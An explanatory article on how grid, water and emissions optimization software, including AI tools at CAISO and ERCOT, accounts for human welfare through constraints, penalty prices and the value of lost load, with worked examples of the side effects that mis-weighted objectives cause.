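# How AI that optimizes power grids, water and emissions should handle harmful side effects

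## What do these AI systems decide, and what is a side effect?

Electric grids, water networks and programs to cut emissions depend on software that turns measurements and forecasts into choices about physical equipment. On a grid, the software may choose which power plants run in the next hour and how much power each produces. In a water system, it may choose when a pump starts or how much water a dam releases, and in an emissions program, whether a battery charges now or at midnight. The software works toward a stated goal, usually the lowest cost and sometimes the least carbon. That goal can leave out needs of the people who depend on the equipment, so a schedule that scores very well can still reduce someone's water pressure or heat. AI safety researchers call this kind of harm a negative side effect.

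Much of this software is older than the present wave of AI. Grid operators were computing least-cost schedules decades before anyone used a neural network in a control room, and plenty of equipment still follows fixed if-then rules. Legal definitions do little to separate old software from new. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory survey of power transmission and distribution, uses the definition in a US statute. It defines AI as, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. Read broadly, that covers a conventional optimizer. The difference still matters for side effects. A badly chosen goal does the same damage in either kind of software, but only a learned model can go wrong because the grid has changed since its training data was collected.

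### From a forecast to a valve

Three kinds of software do the work, often in a chain: forecasting models, mathematical optimizers and learned controllers.

A forecasting model estimates something nobody has measured yet, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the flow into a reservoir after a storm. The model doesn't control any equipment itself, but a utility schedules generation ahead of time to match its forecast. In September 2026, Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced that it would use a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told reporters that an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. If the day is colder than forecast, Santee Cooper has to buy emergency power, which Wilson said can cost up to $100,000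 an hour. If there is no power left to buy, the grid operator has to shed load, which means cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the system running.

An optimizer takes the forecast as given and searches for the actions that score best on a stated measure within stated limits. Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, is one example. Its old operating manual required the US Army Corps of Engineers to keep part of the reservoir empty through the winter to catch floods, whatever the weather forecast. Under a newer scheme, forecast-informed reservoir operations, a model runs dozens of possible inflow sequences for the coming two weeks and calculates how much water the dam must release to keep the risk of overfilling below a set level. Engineers review the result and decide how much to release. The inflow forecasts come from conventional hydrological models, not machine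 learning.

A learned controller gets its rule for acting from data or from trial and error, instead of from an engineer. In reinforcement learning, the best-known version, the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. Google's data-center cooling system learns from data, and it bears on emissions because using less electricity for cooling generally means less carbon. Neural networks trained on the buildings' sensor records estimate how each combination of cooling settings would change energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest estimated energy use that satisfies the safety limits.

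These kinds of AI system overlap. Stewart and colleagues describe neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the standard calculation of the cheapest way to run power plants without overloading the lines. The networks are much faster than the calculation itself, fast enough for near real-time use. In the hybrids they also describe, a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it before it is carried out.

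### Advice and control

Decision-support software recommends actions for a person to take, while active-control software operates the equipment itself, with or without a person's approval. The same program can switch between these roles. Google's cooling system began in 2016 by recommending settings to staff, and by 2018 it was applying them directly, though staff could take back control.

On power grids, older software tends to have more authority than the language models that have recently reached control rooms, which mostly write reports. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, uses a program called security-constrained economic dispatch. About every five minutes, it calculates the cheapest safe output of the available power plants, and the instructions go out without a person approving each one. This is conventional optimization, and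 it has been routine for years.

Stewart and colleagues want utilities to match human oversight to how serious a mistake would be. Software can text customers about outages on its own, but a person should supervise anything that controls a transmission breaker. They recommend starting in "shadow mode", where the software makes suggestions while people continue to make the decisions. Next, people approve each recommendation. The software should control particular functions automatically only after it has met a clear criterion, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. At that rate, a program that acts every five minutes would still make almost three wrong decisions a day, and the percentage doesn't show whom they affect.

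A model can also have physical effects without being a controller. Stewart and colleagues describe sensors and models that monitor fire danger near power lines in regions like California. The models only estimate the probability of fire, but a high estimate can trigger a shutdown that cuts power to the houses on the line. They say the guiding principle is that a temporary loss of power is better than an irreversible fire, injury or death. That is plainly right for most customers, but the shutdown is itself dangerous for someone whose oxygen machine runs off the wall socket.

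### What was running in 2025 and 2026

The deployment described in most detail is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid. Its AI tool handles "outages", which here means equipment shutdowns rather than household blackouts. CAISO's *Generation Outages* (2026), an operating procedure, covers planned and forced shutdowns of generating plants, and the tool also handles shutdowns of transmission equipment. A plant owner who wants to take a turbine apart for maintenance asks for a slot. If reviewers let too many plants shut down in the same week, the region has less spare generating capacity during a heat wave, so these decisions affect households indirectly.

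According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, CAISO's reviewers receive more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, because CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Reviewing each day of outages takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the tool with CAISO and sells it as Genie, so all of this is a vendor's account. Khuhro reports that Genie is now in production. Every night, one of its software agents reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers still make the final decisions.

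This is fairly cautious decision support. When the pilot began, GovTech described a tool that compared a coming outage with past ones on the same equipment and flagged mismatches for operators. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that by July 2025 operators were testing each of four agents separately, out of concern that such systems can hallucinate (produce fluent but false statements). Khuhro gives speeds but no rate of missed problems. Asked at an industry panel how to catch a critical event that the model overlooks, the panelists recommended comparison with older methods and a human reviewer as the second line of defense. Those are sensible answers, but without an error rate, outsiders can't tell how often that second line is needed.

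ERCOT was less advanced in 2025, at least in machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning forecasts in use that August. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much electricity large flexible loads (big customers that can change their demand quickly) will use. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, one day and one week ahead. Each averages the results of several models, and a neural network adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to analyze problems in the market. ERCOT was still developing a tool to find faulty market prices.

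ERCOT listed faster real-time optimization only as a potential use. It also suggested, as another potential use, that language models could recommend actions in an emergency, such as load shedding. That would still be decision support, but much more serious than scheduling maintenance. Walton (2026) reported in December, in a *Machine Learning Curves* article about planning new grid connections, that ERCOT and MIT were working together on machine learning.

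Evidence from the wider industry consists largely of lists of products. Stewart and colleagues sorted utility uses into detection, prediction, optimization and control, and business tasks such as chatbots. They found that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimization, and they put autonomous grid control in their highest-consequence category. Their main example of software acting in a closed loop is Entergy Louisiana's system, which has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. They took these figures from the trade press. Their description also doesn't separate the benefit of predicting which transformers will fail, so that crews can replace them, from the benefit of rerouting power automatically, which is the only part that is active control.

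A second inventory, Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, grades grid-management products on four levels. "Traditional" products show no sign of AI, "emerging" ones have it in development, "hybrid" ones connect to outside AI, and "native" ones have it built in. The laboratory warns that it based these grades on vendors' public claims, which it did not test. The grades also don't show how much a product is allowed to control, since a "native" product might only draw a better chart while a "traditional" one might open and close switches.

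Survey figures also don't show what the software decides. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies call agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, "fully integrated" across the organization. The figure was 24% for "rules-based AI", a label that would cover much ordinary automation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities considering AI, cites cross-sector data in which 95% of organizations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. These findings can all be true, since a company can integrate a tool everywhere and gain little from it.

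Regulators do not know how much AI utilities use either. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. The order defines AI in nearly the same words as the federal statute. It also requires utilities to name the kind of model they use. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) gives classical machine learning and generative AI as examples. A conventional optimizer arguably fits the order's definition of AI but is neither of these kinds of model.

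Some utilities may not be able to say fully what their AI systems decide. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Santee Cooper plans to let agentic AI carry out multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which ones. It also sells water, but the uses it has described concern weather, power demand and finance. Meanwhile, the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

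### A pump and a hill

A small invented example can define the terms. A town pumps water from a well into its pipes and a storage tank. The pump draws 200 kilowatts and has to run ten hours a day, and software chooses which hours. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour from midnight to six, 20 cents from seven to nine in the morning, and 12 cents at other times. Most of the town is in a valley, but a hundred homes are on a hill.

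The *objective* is the quantity that an optimizer minimizes or maximizes. Here it is the day's electricity bill:

minimize Σ c(t) · 200 · x(t)

where c(t) is the price in hour t, and x(t) is 1 if the pump runs in that hour and 0 if it does not. The cheapest answer runs the pump for all six night hours and four of the 12-cent hours, for $192 a day. The pump stands idle from seven to nine, when power is dearest.

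Those are also the hours when everybody showers. With the pump off and the whole town drawing on the tank, pressure on the hill drops to 12 meters of head, enough to hold up a column of water 12 meters high. The utility's standard is 20 meters, and the hill would get 26 with the pump on. So a hundred households have only a trickle of water at breakfast, while people in the valley notice nothing. The optimizer has still solved its problem correctly. The low pressure is a *side effect*, meaning a change the optimizer causes that its objective and constraints do not count, or count too little.

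The utility can repair the schedule by adding a *hard constraint*, a limit that no accepted solution may break. In this case, hilltop pressure must be at least 20 meters in every hour. The pump now runs from seven to nine instead of during two of the 12-cent hours, which raises the bill by $32. But if the pump breaks down, no schedule can meet the limit, so the optimizer returns no schedule when the operators most need one.

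A *soft constraint* avoids that. It is a limit that the optimizer may break at a set price, here λ dollars for each meter of missing pressure in each hour. With p(t) as the pressure on the hill, the problem becomes:

minimize Σ c(t) · 200 · x(t) + λ · Σ max(0, 20 − p(t))

Leaving the pump off lowers water pressure on the hill by 8 meters for two hours, or 16 meter-hours. Running it costs an extra $32, so the optimizer runs it only if λ is above $2 per meter-hour. At $1, the optimizer leaves the pump off even though the model penalizes the low pressure. At $3, it runs the pump on ordinary days. But if a shortage raises the breakfast price of electricity to 60 cents, running the pump costs an extra $192, which exceeds the $48 penalty, so the optimizer leaves it off and the taps on the hill slow down again.

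| Version of the schedule | Breakfast price | Electricity bill | Hilltop pressure at breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 20 cents | $192 | 12 m |
| Hard limit of 20 m | 20 cents | $224 | 26 m |
| Penalty of $1 | 20 cents | $192 | 12 m |
| Penalty of $3 | 20 cents | $224 | 26 m |
| Penalty of $3 | 60 cents | $192 | 12 m |
| Hard limit of 20 m | 60 cents | $384 | 26 m |

An optimizer tends to violate a soft constraint when the system is under stress, which is when people may need the constraint most. Grid operators set many of their penalty prices very high for this reason.

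The utility could also leave the formula unchanged and require a person to approve each schedule before it runs. An operator who grew up on the hill would quickly reject the first version. Unlike a formula, an operator can catch needs that nobody thought to write down, but only if they have time to look and their screen shows hilltop pressure as well as the bill.

Real contracts already contain limits of this kind for parties able to ask for them. Emerald AI sells software that lowers a data center's power use when the grid is under strain. Its head of product, Mansi Shah, told Utility Dive that utilities keep full authority over dispatch, while data centers set "hard floors" that protect their critical workloads under all circumstances. Data centers negotiate these floors before signing, but the hundred homes have no such contract, so someone at the utility has to consider them.

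### Four sources of harm

The hill can lose its water for four different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A model may leave out something people need. The model behind the first schedule did not include pressure, so no software setting could have protected it. With better forecasts and a faster optimizer, the software would only have produced the same bad schedule sooner. Someone has to notice the missing need and add it to the model, or be ready to catch the problems its absence causes.

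A need may be in the model but have too little weight, as with the $1 penalty. This is harder to spot, because an auditor will find a line for hilltop pressure in the software and may conclude that the need is covered. It is also harder to settle, because engineers cannot determine the right weight by measuring pressure. If the hill's residents would gladly accept $50 each for one bad morning, the 60-cent schedule may be a fair bargain, provided somebody pays them.

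A burden may fall on a few people while the totals look fine. Suppose the utility applies its pressure limit to the average across the town's 2,000 homes. If the 1,900 homes in the valley get 45 meters at breakfast and the 100 on the hill get 12, the average is still about 43, more than twice the standard. Adding up penalties can hide the same problem, because the sum is the same whether a hundred districts each have one bad morning or one district has a hundred. An optimizer that looks for the place where a shortfall least affects its objective will tend to pick the same place every day.

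The last source of side effects is a wrong input, such as a bad forecast. ERCOT traced most of the pricing errors in its real-time market to faulty data going into its dispatch program, and the rule-based checks then in use could miss some of those problems for more than six months. In the town with the pump, the model may treat the hill's pressure as a hard limit and still fail on a public holiday, when people sleep in and use water for breakfast at half past nine, after the pump has stopped. A heavier penalty on low pressure would change nothing, because the schedule kept pressure within the limit for the demand that was forecast. A safety margin in the limit would help, as would a gauge on the hill that starts the pump when pressure drops, regardless of the schedule.

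## How is human welfare written into power-grid software?

*Economic dispatch*, the calculation that ERCOT's software repeats about every five minutes, is the same kind of problem as the town with the pump, but with hundreds of power plants instead of one motor. Its formula has no term for health, warmth or safety. It represents people only as demand, measured in megawatts at each point on the network, so a megawatt for a dialysis clinic counts the same as one for a car dealership.

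Power-grid software accounts for human welfare through the penalty prices in its optimization formula, and through the lists and rules that utilities use when the formula produces no good solution. Nearly all of this is conventional optimization or rule-based automation, not machine learning.

### The dispatch formula

Stripped of detail, the problem is:

minimize Σ c(g) · P(g) + U · u + Σ L(k) · s(k)

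Here P(g) is the output of power plant g, and c(g) is its price per megawatt-hour. The quantity u is demand that goes unserved, and s(k) is the overload on line k. U and L(k) are the penalty prices for them. Four conditions apply:

- Supply plus unserved demand equals total demand.
- Every plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The flow on every line stays within the line's limit, plus any overload s(k).
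- The flows would still stay within limits after the failure of any single line or plant, again plus any overload.

Engineers call the last condition "N-1". When a line fails, its power shifts to neighboring lines almost at once, so the program has to leave spare capacity on them beforehand. A line can therefore count as overloaded in the formula even when it is running well below its physical limit.

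The plants' output limits are hard constraints, because a 40 MW plant can't produce 50 MW at any price. The other constraints are soft, meaning the program can violate them for a penalty. ERCOT's program is similar. Its objective, described in *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), adds up the cost of generation, the cost of reserves, and penalties for mismatches between supply and demand and for overloaded lines. The penalty for an overload under present conditions is $5,251 per megawatt. For an overload that would appear only after a failure, the penalty is $4,500 on lines above 200 kilovolts and as little as $2,800 on lines below 100 kilovolts.

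The Texas Administrative Code's *Wholesale Market Design for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas* also lists "maximizing the sum of consumer and producer surplus" among the principles for setting ERCOT's prices. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for their electricity, minus what they did pay. Customers' welfare is therefore measured by their willingness to pay, which is limited by how much money they have.

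### Ten megawatts short

Suppose a town needs 100 MW. Its own plant can produce 40 MW, and a line can bring in 50 MW of cheap remote power at $30 per megawatt-hour, which leaves the town 10 MW short. The solver (the part of the program that searches for the cheapest answer) can schedule 60 MW on the 50 MW line, or it can leave 10 MW of demand unserved.

Suppose the penalties are $4,000 per megawatt-hour for overloading the line and $10,000 for unserved demand. An hour of overloading then costs $41,800 ($1,800 for remote power and $40,000 in penalties), while an hour of cutting off customers costs $101,500, so the solver overloads the line. If an engineer raises the line penalty to $12,000, overloading costs $121,800, and the solver cuts off 10 MW of customers instead. These totals leave out the local plant's fuel, which costs the same either way because the plant runs at full output.

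| Line penalty | Penalty for unserved demand | Cost of overloading | Cost of cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $10,000 | $41,800 | $101,500 | Line overloaded by 10 MW |
| $12,000 | $10,000 | $121,800 | $101,500 | Customers lose 10 MW |
| $4,000 | $3,500 | $41,800 | $36,500 | Customers lose 10 MW |

The town is the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two penalties, apart from a small correction for the price of power. With the penalty for unserved demand at $10,000, the solver overloads the line by the full 10 MW when the line penalty is just below $9,970, and cuts the full 10 MW of demand when it is just above.

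Cutting some customers' power is sometimes better than overloading a line. A line carrying 20% more than its limit heats up and sags, and it may trip, in which case the town would lose all 60 MW of its remote power. If the chance of a trip in that hour is above one in six, cutting 10 MW for certain leaves fewer people without power on average. The formula doesn't include that probability, so whoever chose the line penalty had to make one rough guess for every line of that voltage.

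The ratio can also change by accident. If the same line would be overloaded after several failures, the program may include a separate limit for each failure, each with its own penalty. In ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026), the Lower Colorado River Authority argued that this duplication multiplies costs for customers with no benefit. In the invented town, three copies of a $4,000 penalty would add up to $12,000, enough to switch the result from an overloaded line to a blackout. The authority's proposal, which an ERCOT committee sent forward in July 2026, would activate only the limit with the highest overload and leave the penalty prices unchanged.

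ERCOT sets the ratio deliberately for some interconnection reliability operating limits, which are limits whose breach could set off cascading blackouts. If the standard $5,251 penalty is too low to protect such a limit, ERCOT can calculate a higher one. Staff take the penalty for undersupply, subtract the lowest price assumed for a chosen plant, and divide by the share of that plant's output that flows across the limit. The earlier $9,970 figure comes from the same calculation with a share of 100%. Any higher penalty would make the solver leave the whole system short of power to protect the limit. ERCOT chooses the plant so that losing the generation at stake would lower the grid's frequency by about a tenth of a hertz.

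With ordinary lines, the penalty for undersupply is larger than the penalty for overloading the line. ERCOT sets the undersupply penalty at the value of lost load plus the cap on generators' offers plus $4,052.01. With the $2,000 cap in ERCOT's own examples, the last two terms alone add up to $6,052.01, which is more than any of the standard line penalties. ERCOT also balances supply and demand across the whole system rather than in each town, so the program can't single out one town to cut. In the town's situation, it would show an overloaded line and staff would take over. They can switch lines, start more plants, override a plant's limits or use a load-shedding plan.

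### When people take over from the solver

A situation much like the invented town's arose in New Orleans on May 25, 2025. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had enough power elsewhere but couldn't deliver it to the city, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025). Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025) recounts that MISO had already called on plants' emergency output, curtailed power trades and reconfigured the network. MISO's human operators, following a procedure, then chose to protect a transmission line by telling two utilities to cut specific amounts of load within 30 minutes. About 100,000 customers lost power on a hot holiday weekend. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* discusses the kind of limit involved,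 an interconnection reliability operating limit.

Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, describes a better outcome that September, when the failure of a major 500-kilovolt line overloaded two other parts of MISO's southern network. Operators raised the top penalty for those overloads to $8,000 per megawatt-hour, started 700 MW of generation, manually ordered some plants to raise or lower their output, and avoided cutting off customers. Milton, who works for MISO's independent market monitor, credits the operators' speed but finds that better penalty curves would have balanced the two overloads at much lower cost than the manual orders.

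Making every penalty enormous would cause problems because the penalties also set market prices. ERCOT gives the example of a line that nearby plants can barely relieve, because moving output from one plant to another changes the line's flow by only 2% of the amount moved. Bringing in a plant that charges $2,000 would require a line penalty of $100,000. If the overload persisted anyway, customers at a badly placed point on the network could face a congestion charge of $50,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $2,626 under the present penalty.

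ERCOT lowers the penalty on lines that dispatch repeatedly fails to relieve, for instance after more than 20 hours of unresolved overload in 30 days. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) explains that it reviews those lines every year. The rule makes sense because a high price that can't change power flows only transfers money. But it also means the formula may set the lowest penalties on the lines whose overloads are hardest to relieve.

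ERCOT's day-ahead market uses much larger penalties, from $300,000 to $1.05 million for exceeding line limits and $5 million for a mismatch between supply and demand. Penalties this large mostly set the order in which the software relaxes constraints, starting with low-voltage line limits and ending with the balance of supply and demand. An authorized operator can change the penalties, but only if the responsible director agrees.

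### The value of lost load

The *value of lost load* is the dollar value placed on each megawatt-hour that customers wanted but did not get. MISO uses it to cap market prices and to set the price during load shedding. It was $3,500 from 2007 until 2025, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission allowed MISO to raise it to $10,000 by early fall, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* (2025).

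In *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, a set of MISO slides, Hansen (2024) explains where both numbers came from. In 2007, MISO gave a weight of 85% to a median household value of $1,470 and 15% to the value for service businesses, $15,250, which was the lowest among small businesses. The weighted average was $3,537, which MISO rounded down. The same weights applied to 2023 estimates give $13,639 for a one-hour outage and $8,241 for a two-hour outage, and MISO settled on $10,000.

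Households account for only 35% of the weight in MISO's system-wide estimate, which comes to $36,889 for one hour. The 85% reflects who is likely to lose power. Hansen writes that local operators often put households earlier in their load-shedding plans because households have a much lower value of lost load. This is somewhat circular, because the low value leads operators to cut households earlier, which then keeps the official value low.

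MISO's proposal used a figure close to the larger one, $35,000, to price shortages of reserves, the spare capacity that an operator keeps ready. This puts a price on the risk to customers before anyone loses power. The proposal multiplied the $35,000 by the probability that a given shortage would lead to load shedding, and capped the result at $6,000. If that probability is 10%, a missing megawatt-hour of reserve costs $3,500.

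The proposal also included "circuit breakers" that lower the value to $5,000 after four hours of load shedding and to $2,000 in an emergency that lasts for days. MISO intends them to limit financial damage to companies in the market. In MISO's survey-based estimates, the value per megawatt-hour does fall for longer outages. But the total harm of an outage keeps growing, and for someone in an unheated house the tenth hour may well be worse than the first.

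| Operator or country | Value per megawatt-hour | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, customer survey | $35,685 | Planning |
| ERCOT, dispatch | Value of lost load + offer cap + $4,052.01 | Penalty for undersupply |
| MISO, market | $10,000 | Price cap, and price during load shedding |
| MISO, reserves (as proposed) | $35,000 × probability of load shedding, up to $6,000 | Price of missing reserves |
| Great Britain | £23,271 | Network planning and regulation |

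### Asking people what a blackout costs

Most of these values come from surveys. For Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), a consulting firm emailed Texas customers in spring 2024 and asked them to imagine particular outages. The survey asked households if they would pay a stated fee to a fictional company for backup power during that one outage. Anyone who accepted a low fee then saw a higher one, and anyone who refused a high fee saw a lower one. A statistical model estimated average willingness to pay from the yes and no answers.

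That average was $7.03 to avoid a one-hour outage and $11.72 to avoid two hours, plus $1.38 for each further hour up to 16. Dividing $7.03 by the roughly 1.8 kilowatt-hours that a home uses in an hour gives $3,964 per megawatt-hour. Brattle asked businesses to estimate their costs directly. The result was $22,721 per megawatt-hour for medium and large businesses and $666,907 for small ones. The small-business figure is so high because a small shop can lose a day's sales while using hardly any electricity. Weighting each class by its electricity use produced the overall $35,685, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. Staff at the Texas utility commission proposed $30,000 to give small businesses less weight, but the commissioners said they were comfortable with the higher figure, Utility Dive reported.

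Only 3.4% of the invited households and 1.2% of the businesses completed the survey, and nobody without an email address could take part. Brattle adjusted the household answers for income, electricity use, urban location, health needs and working from home, and the results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the households that responded may still differ from the rest in ways the adjustment didn't cover.

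A deeper problem is that low values may reflect a lower ability to pay, as Brattle's own review of earlier studies notes. Someone with $5 left until payday will turn down a $7 backup service however much they need it, and the survey will record a low value for electricity.

The results for health are also hard to accept as a measure of harm. Households with medical needs for power would pay more than others to avoid short outages, but the gap closes as outages get longer. Yet someone whose home oxygen machine has a four-hour battery is in danger from the fifth hour. The average household would pay only $43.60 to avoid three days without power, and Brattle warns against using its multi-day values directly to plan for outages that long. Electricity North West, a British network company, reached a similar view in its *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions*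 (2025), which starts from the value of lost load and adds harms specific to long outages.

Great Britain's figure shows how a value per megawatt-hour can mislead. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* estimated £23,271, almost the same as the £23,575 (in 2025 prices) from a 2011 study. But customers now want less compensation for a short outage and also use less electricity, and the two changes nearly cancel out. NERA also found that people care more about keeping power in winter, yet the winter value per megawatt-hour is lower than the summer one because homes use more electricity in winter. As an invented example, if a household values an hour of power at £6 in winter, when it uses 1 kilowatt-hour, and at £5 in summer, when it uses 0.7, the values per megawatt-hour are £6,000 in winter and about £7,140 in summer, which wrongly suggests that people mind winter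 blackouts less.

### How often supply may fall short

Planners also account for welfare years ahead, when they decide how much generating capacity a region needs. MISO auction slides reproduced in Public Citizen's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* refer to a "1-in-10" target, which by convention means an expected shortage on about one day in ten years. Planners simulate many years of weather and breakdowns and count the days on which supply falls short. A brief cut to one suburb counts the same as a night-long cut to half the region. The count also includes only shortages of generation, so a region can meet the target and still have a blackout like the one in New Orleans, which was caused by a shortage of usable power lines.

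British law leaves more to judgment. It requires DESNZ, the government's energy department, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, to assess whether supply can meet consumers' "reasonable demands".

Economists would rather derive the target from the value of lost load. Brattle explains that reliability is at its efficient level when one more improvement would cost as much as the outages it would prevent. Suppose an extra megawatt of capacity costs $100,000 a year. If the value of lost load is $35,685 per megawatt-hour, the capacity is worth building if it would prevent about 2.8 hours of shortage a year. At the household value of $3,964, it would have to prevent about 25 hours. Planners who expected to cut off only households, and used only the household value, would accept about nine times as many hours of shortage.

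### Choosing who loses power

An order to shed load specifies how many megawatts to cut, and the local utility has to choose which streets lose power. It cuts power mostly by opening breakers on feeders, the local lines that can each serve hundreds or thousands of customers. A critical-load list marks the feeders to leave on, such as the one that supplies a hospital.

The shops and apartments next to the hospital keep their power as well. A patient who uses a ventilator at home may also be on a list, but the utility can't power one house on a feeder it has shut off, so the listing may bring only a warning call. The lists depend on someone registering and keeping the entry current. Brattle's survey relied on respondents to report critical status, and Brattle couldn't verify their answers or tell how common that status was across the region.

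Some customers don't need to be on a list to be protected from outages. Large industrial users that connect directly to the transmission system rarely lose power in Texas, even in long and deep shortages, because utilities shed load on the local distribution network. When Brattle left those users out, its estimate of the overall value of lost load rose from $35,685 to $61,394. Brattle suggests that the higher figure may be more relevant to decisions about preventing load shedding, since it covers the customers whose power is at risk. ERCOT recommended the lower figure, partly because it knew of no other region that excluded these users.

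Rotation rules limit how long any one feeder stays off. Suppose a utility has to cut 20% of its demand, and protected feeders carry half of the total. Each unprotected feeder then has to be off 40% of the time, or 24 minutes in every hour. If the utility has to cut 50%, every unprotected feeder has to stay off and the outages can't rotate, which is roughly what happened to many neighborhoods in the 2021 Texas blackout. Each new entry on the critical list lengthens the outages for everyone else, so a utility can't list everybody who has a good reason to be protected.

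### Temperature limits in thermostat programs

Thermostat programs let a utility or its contractor turn down thousands of air conditioners for an hour or two when power is short. The optimizer in these programs can have a constraint on room temperature, which people feel. ERCOT's proposed household program would include smart thermostats, electric-car charging and home batteries, and would cap participation at 500 MW, according to Brattle's *An Assessment of ERCOT's Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* (2026).

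The way engineers write that constraint affects how hot each home can get. They can set a ceiling, such as 78°F, or an offset, such as no more than 3°F above the household's chosen setting. Under the offset, a home at 72°F could warm to 75°F, which most people would barely notice, but a retired couple who keep their home at 80°F to save money could end up at 83°F. The ceiling would leave the couple's home at 80°F but could warm the first home by six degrees.

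Both versions also rely on one sensor, often in a hallway, while the bedroom upstairs may be much hotter, so an override button is worth having even with a carefully chosen limit. It lets the person in the room respond to heat that the sensor misses, provided that they are awake and able to reach the button.

### Replacing the solver with a neural network

To train a neural network to imitate optimal power flow, engineers run the solver on many thousands of combinations of demand, prices and equipment failures, then adjust the network until its outputs come close to the solver's. The trained network is fast because it doesn't search for the cheapest schedule.

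A trained network inherits every choice in the original formula, including the penalty prices. Suppose engineers train a network for the invented town with penalties of $4,000 for overloading the line and $3,500 for unserved demand. It learns to cut off customers rather than overload the line. If the operator later raises the penalty for unserved demand to $10,000, a solver can be updated by changing one number, but the network will keep cutting off customers until someone retrains it. Engineers can avoid this by making the penalties an input to the network, but then the training examples have to cover values that operators might use only in an emergency, such as MISO's $8,000.

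The training examples might mix different penalties, with nothing in the network's inputs to show which applied. For instance, half the examples might overload the line by 10 MW and the other half might cut 10 MW of customer demand. A network trained to minimize its average squared error would then predict 5 MW of overload and 5 MW of cuts. No ratio of the two penalties would make that split score better than both of the original solutions.

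A network's answer also may not be guaranteed to respect the limits. When the town needs exactly 90 MW, the solver runs the local plant at 40 MW and the line at 50 MW. If a network sets the plant 1% too low, at 39.6 MW, the line has to carry 50.4 MW, which is over its limit. The cheapest schedule often runs lines right at their limits, so even small errors can overload them. If errors are as likely to be high as low, about half will cause a violation.

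Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. A town like this one might be short of power in five of the 8,760 hours in a year. A network that was wrong in all five could still match the solver 99.94% of the time. Shortages are also rare in historical data, so engineers have to add them to the training set.

One remedy is the physics-based check in the hybrids that Stewart and colleagues describe. If the neural network's proposal breaks a limit, a conventional solver can repair it or start again, though this uses up some of the time saved. The check can catch an overloaded line, but it doesn't test whether $4,000 was the right penalty for overloading it. A repair that uses the old penalties will cut off the same customers as before.

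## How is human welfare written into water allocation software?

On a grid, ERCOT's program starts almost afresh every five minutes. A reservoir is different, because the water that a dam releases in March is not there in August. Software for reservoirs and river basins therefore keeps a running account of storage:

S(t+1) = S(t) + I(t) − R(t) − E(t)

S(t) is the water in the reservoir at the start of period t, I(t) is the inflow, R(t) is the release and E(t) is evaporation. In each period the model takes an inflow from a forecast or past records, chooses a release, and carries the remaining water into the next period.

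The uses of a reservoir's water conflict. Cities want the reservoir full before the dry season, while people who live downstream want empty space in it to catch floods. Farms need most of their water in summer, hydropower plants earn most when electricity prices are high, and fish need enough water in the river at all times. Engineers encode the priorities among these uses in three ways, all of them mostly conventional software: operating curves, ranked weights, or a search that returns many compromises for people to choose from.

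### Operating curves

An operating curve, or guide curve, sets how much water a reservoir should hold on each day of the year, with the space above it reserved for floods. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the traditional curve for that lake as 68,400 acre-feet in winter and 111,000 in summer (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic meters). When a storm pushes the lake above the curve, the Army Corps of Engineers releases the excess as fast as feasible. When the lake is below the curve, a local agency called Sonoma Water controls the releases.

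The curve contains no figure for drinking water. Households depend on whatever is stored below the curve, so they can run short if the Corps empties the flood space in winter and the spring is dry. The river's minimum flow has a set figure, which the assessment lists among the "hard (inviolable)" constraints. Some legal rights apply before the water reaches the lake. The Potter Valley Irrigation District, for example, can divert up to 50 cubic feet per second upstream, so its right appears in the model only as a smaller inflow, and the model cannot reallocate that water.

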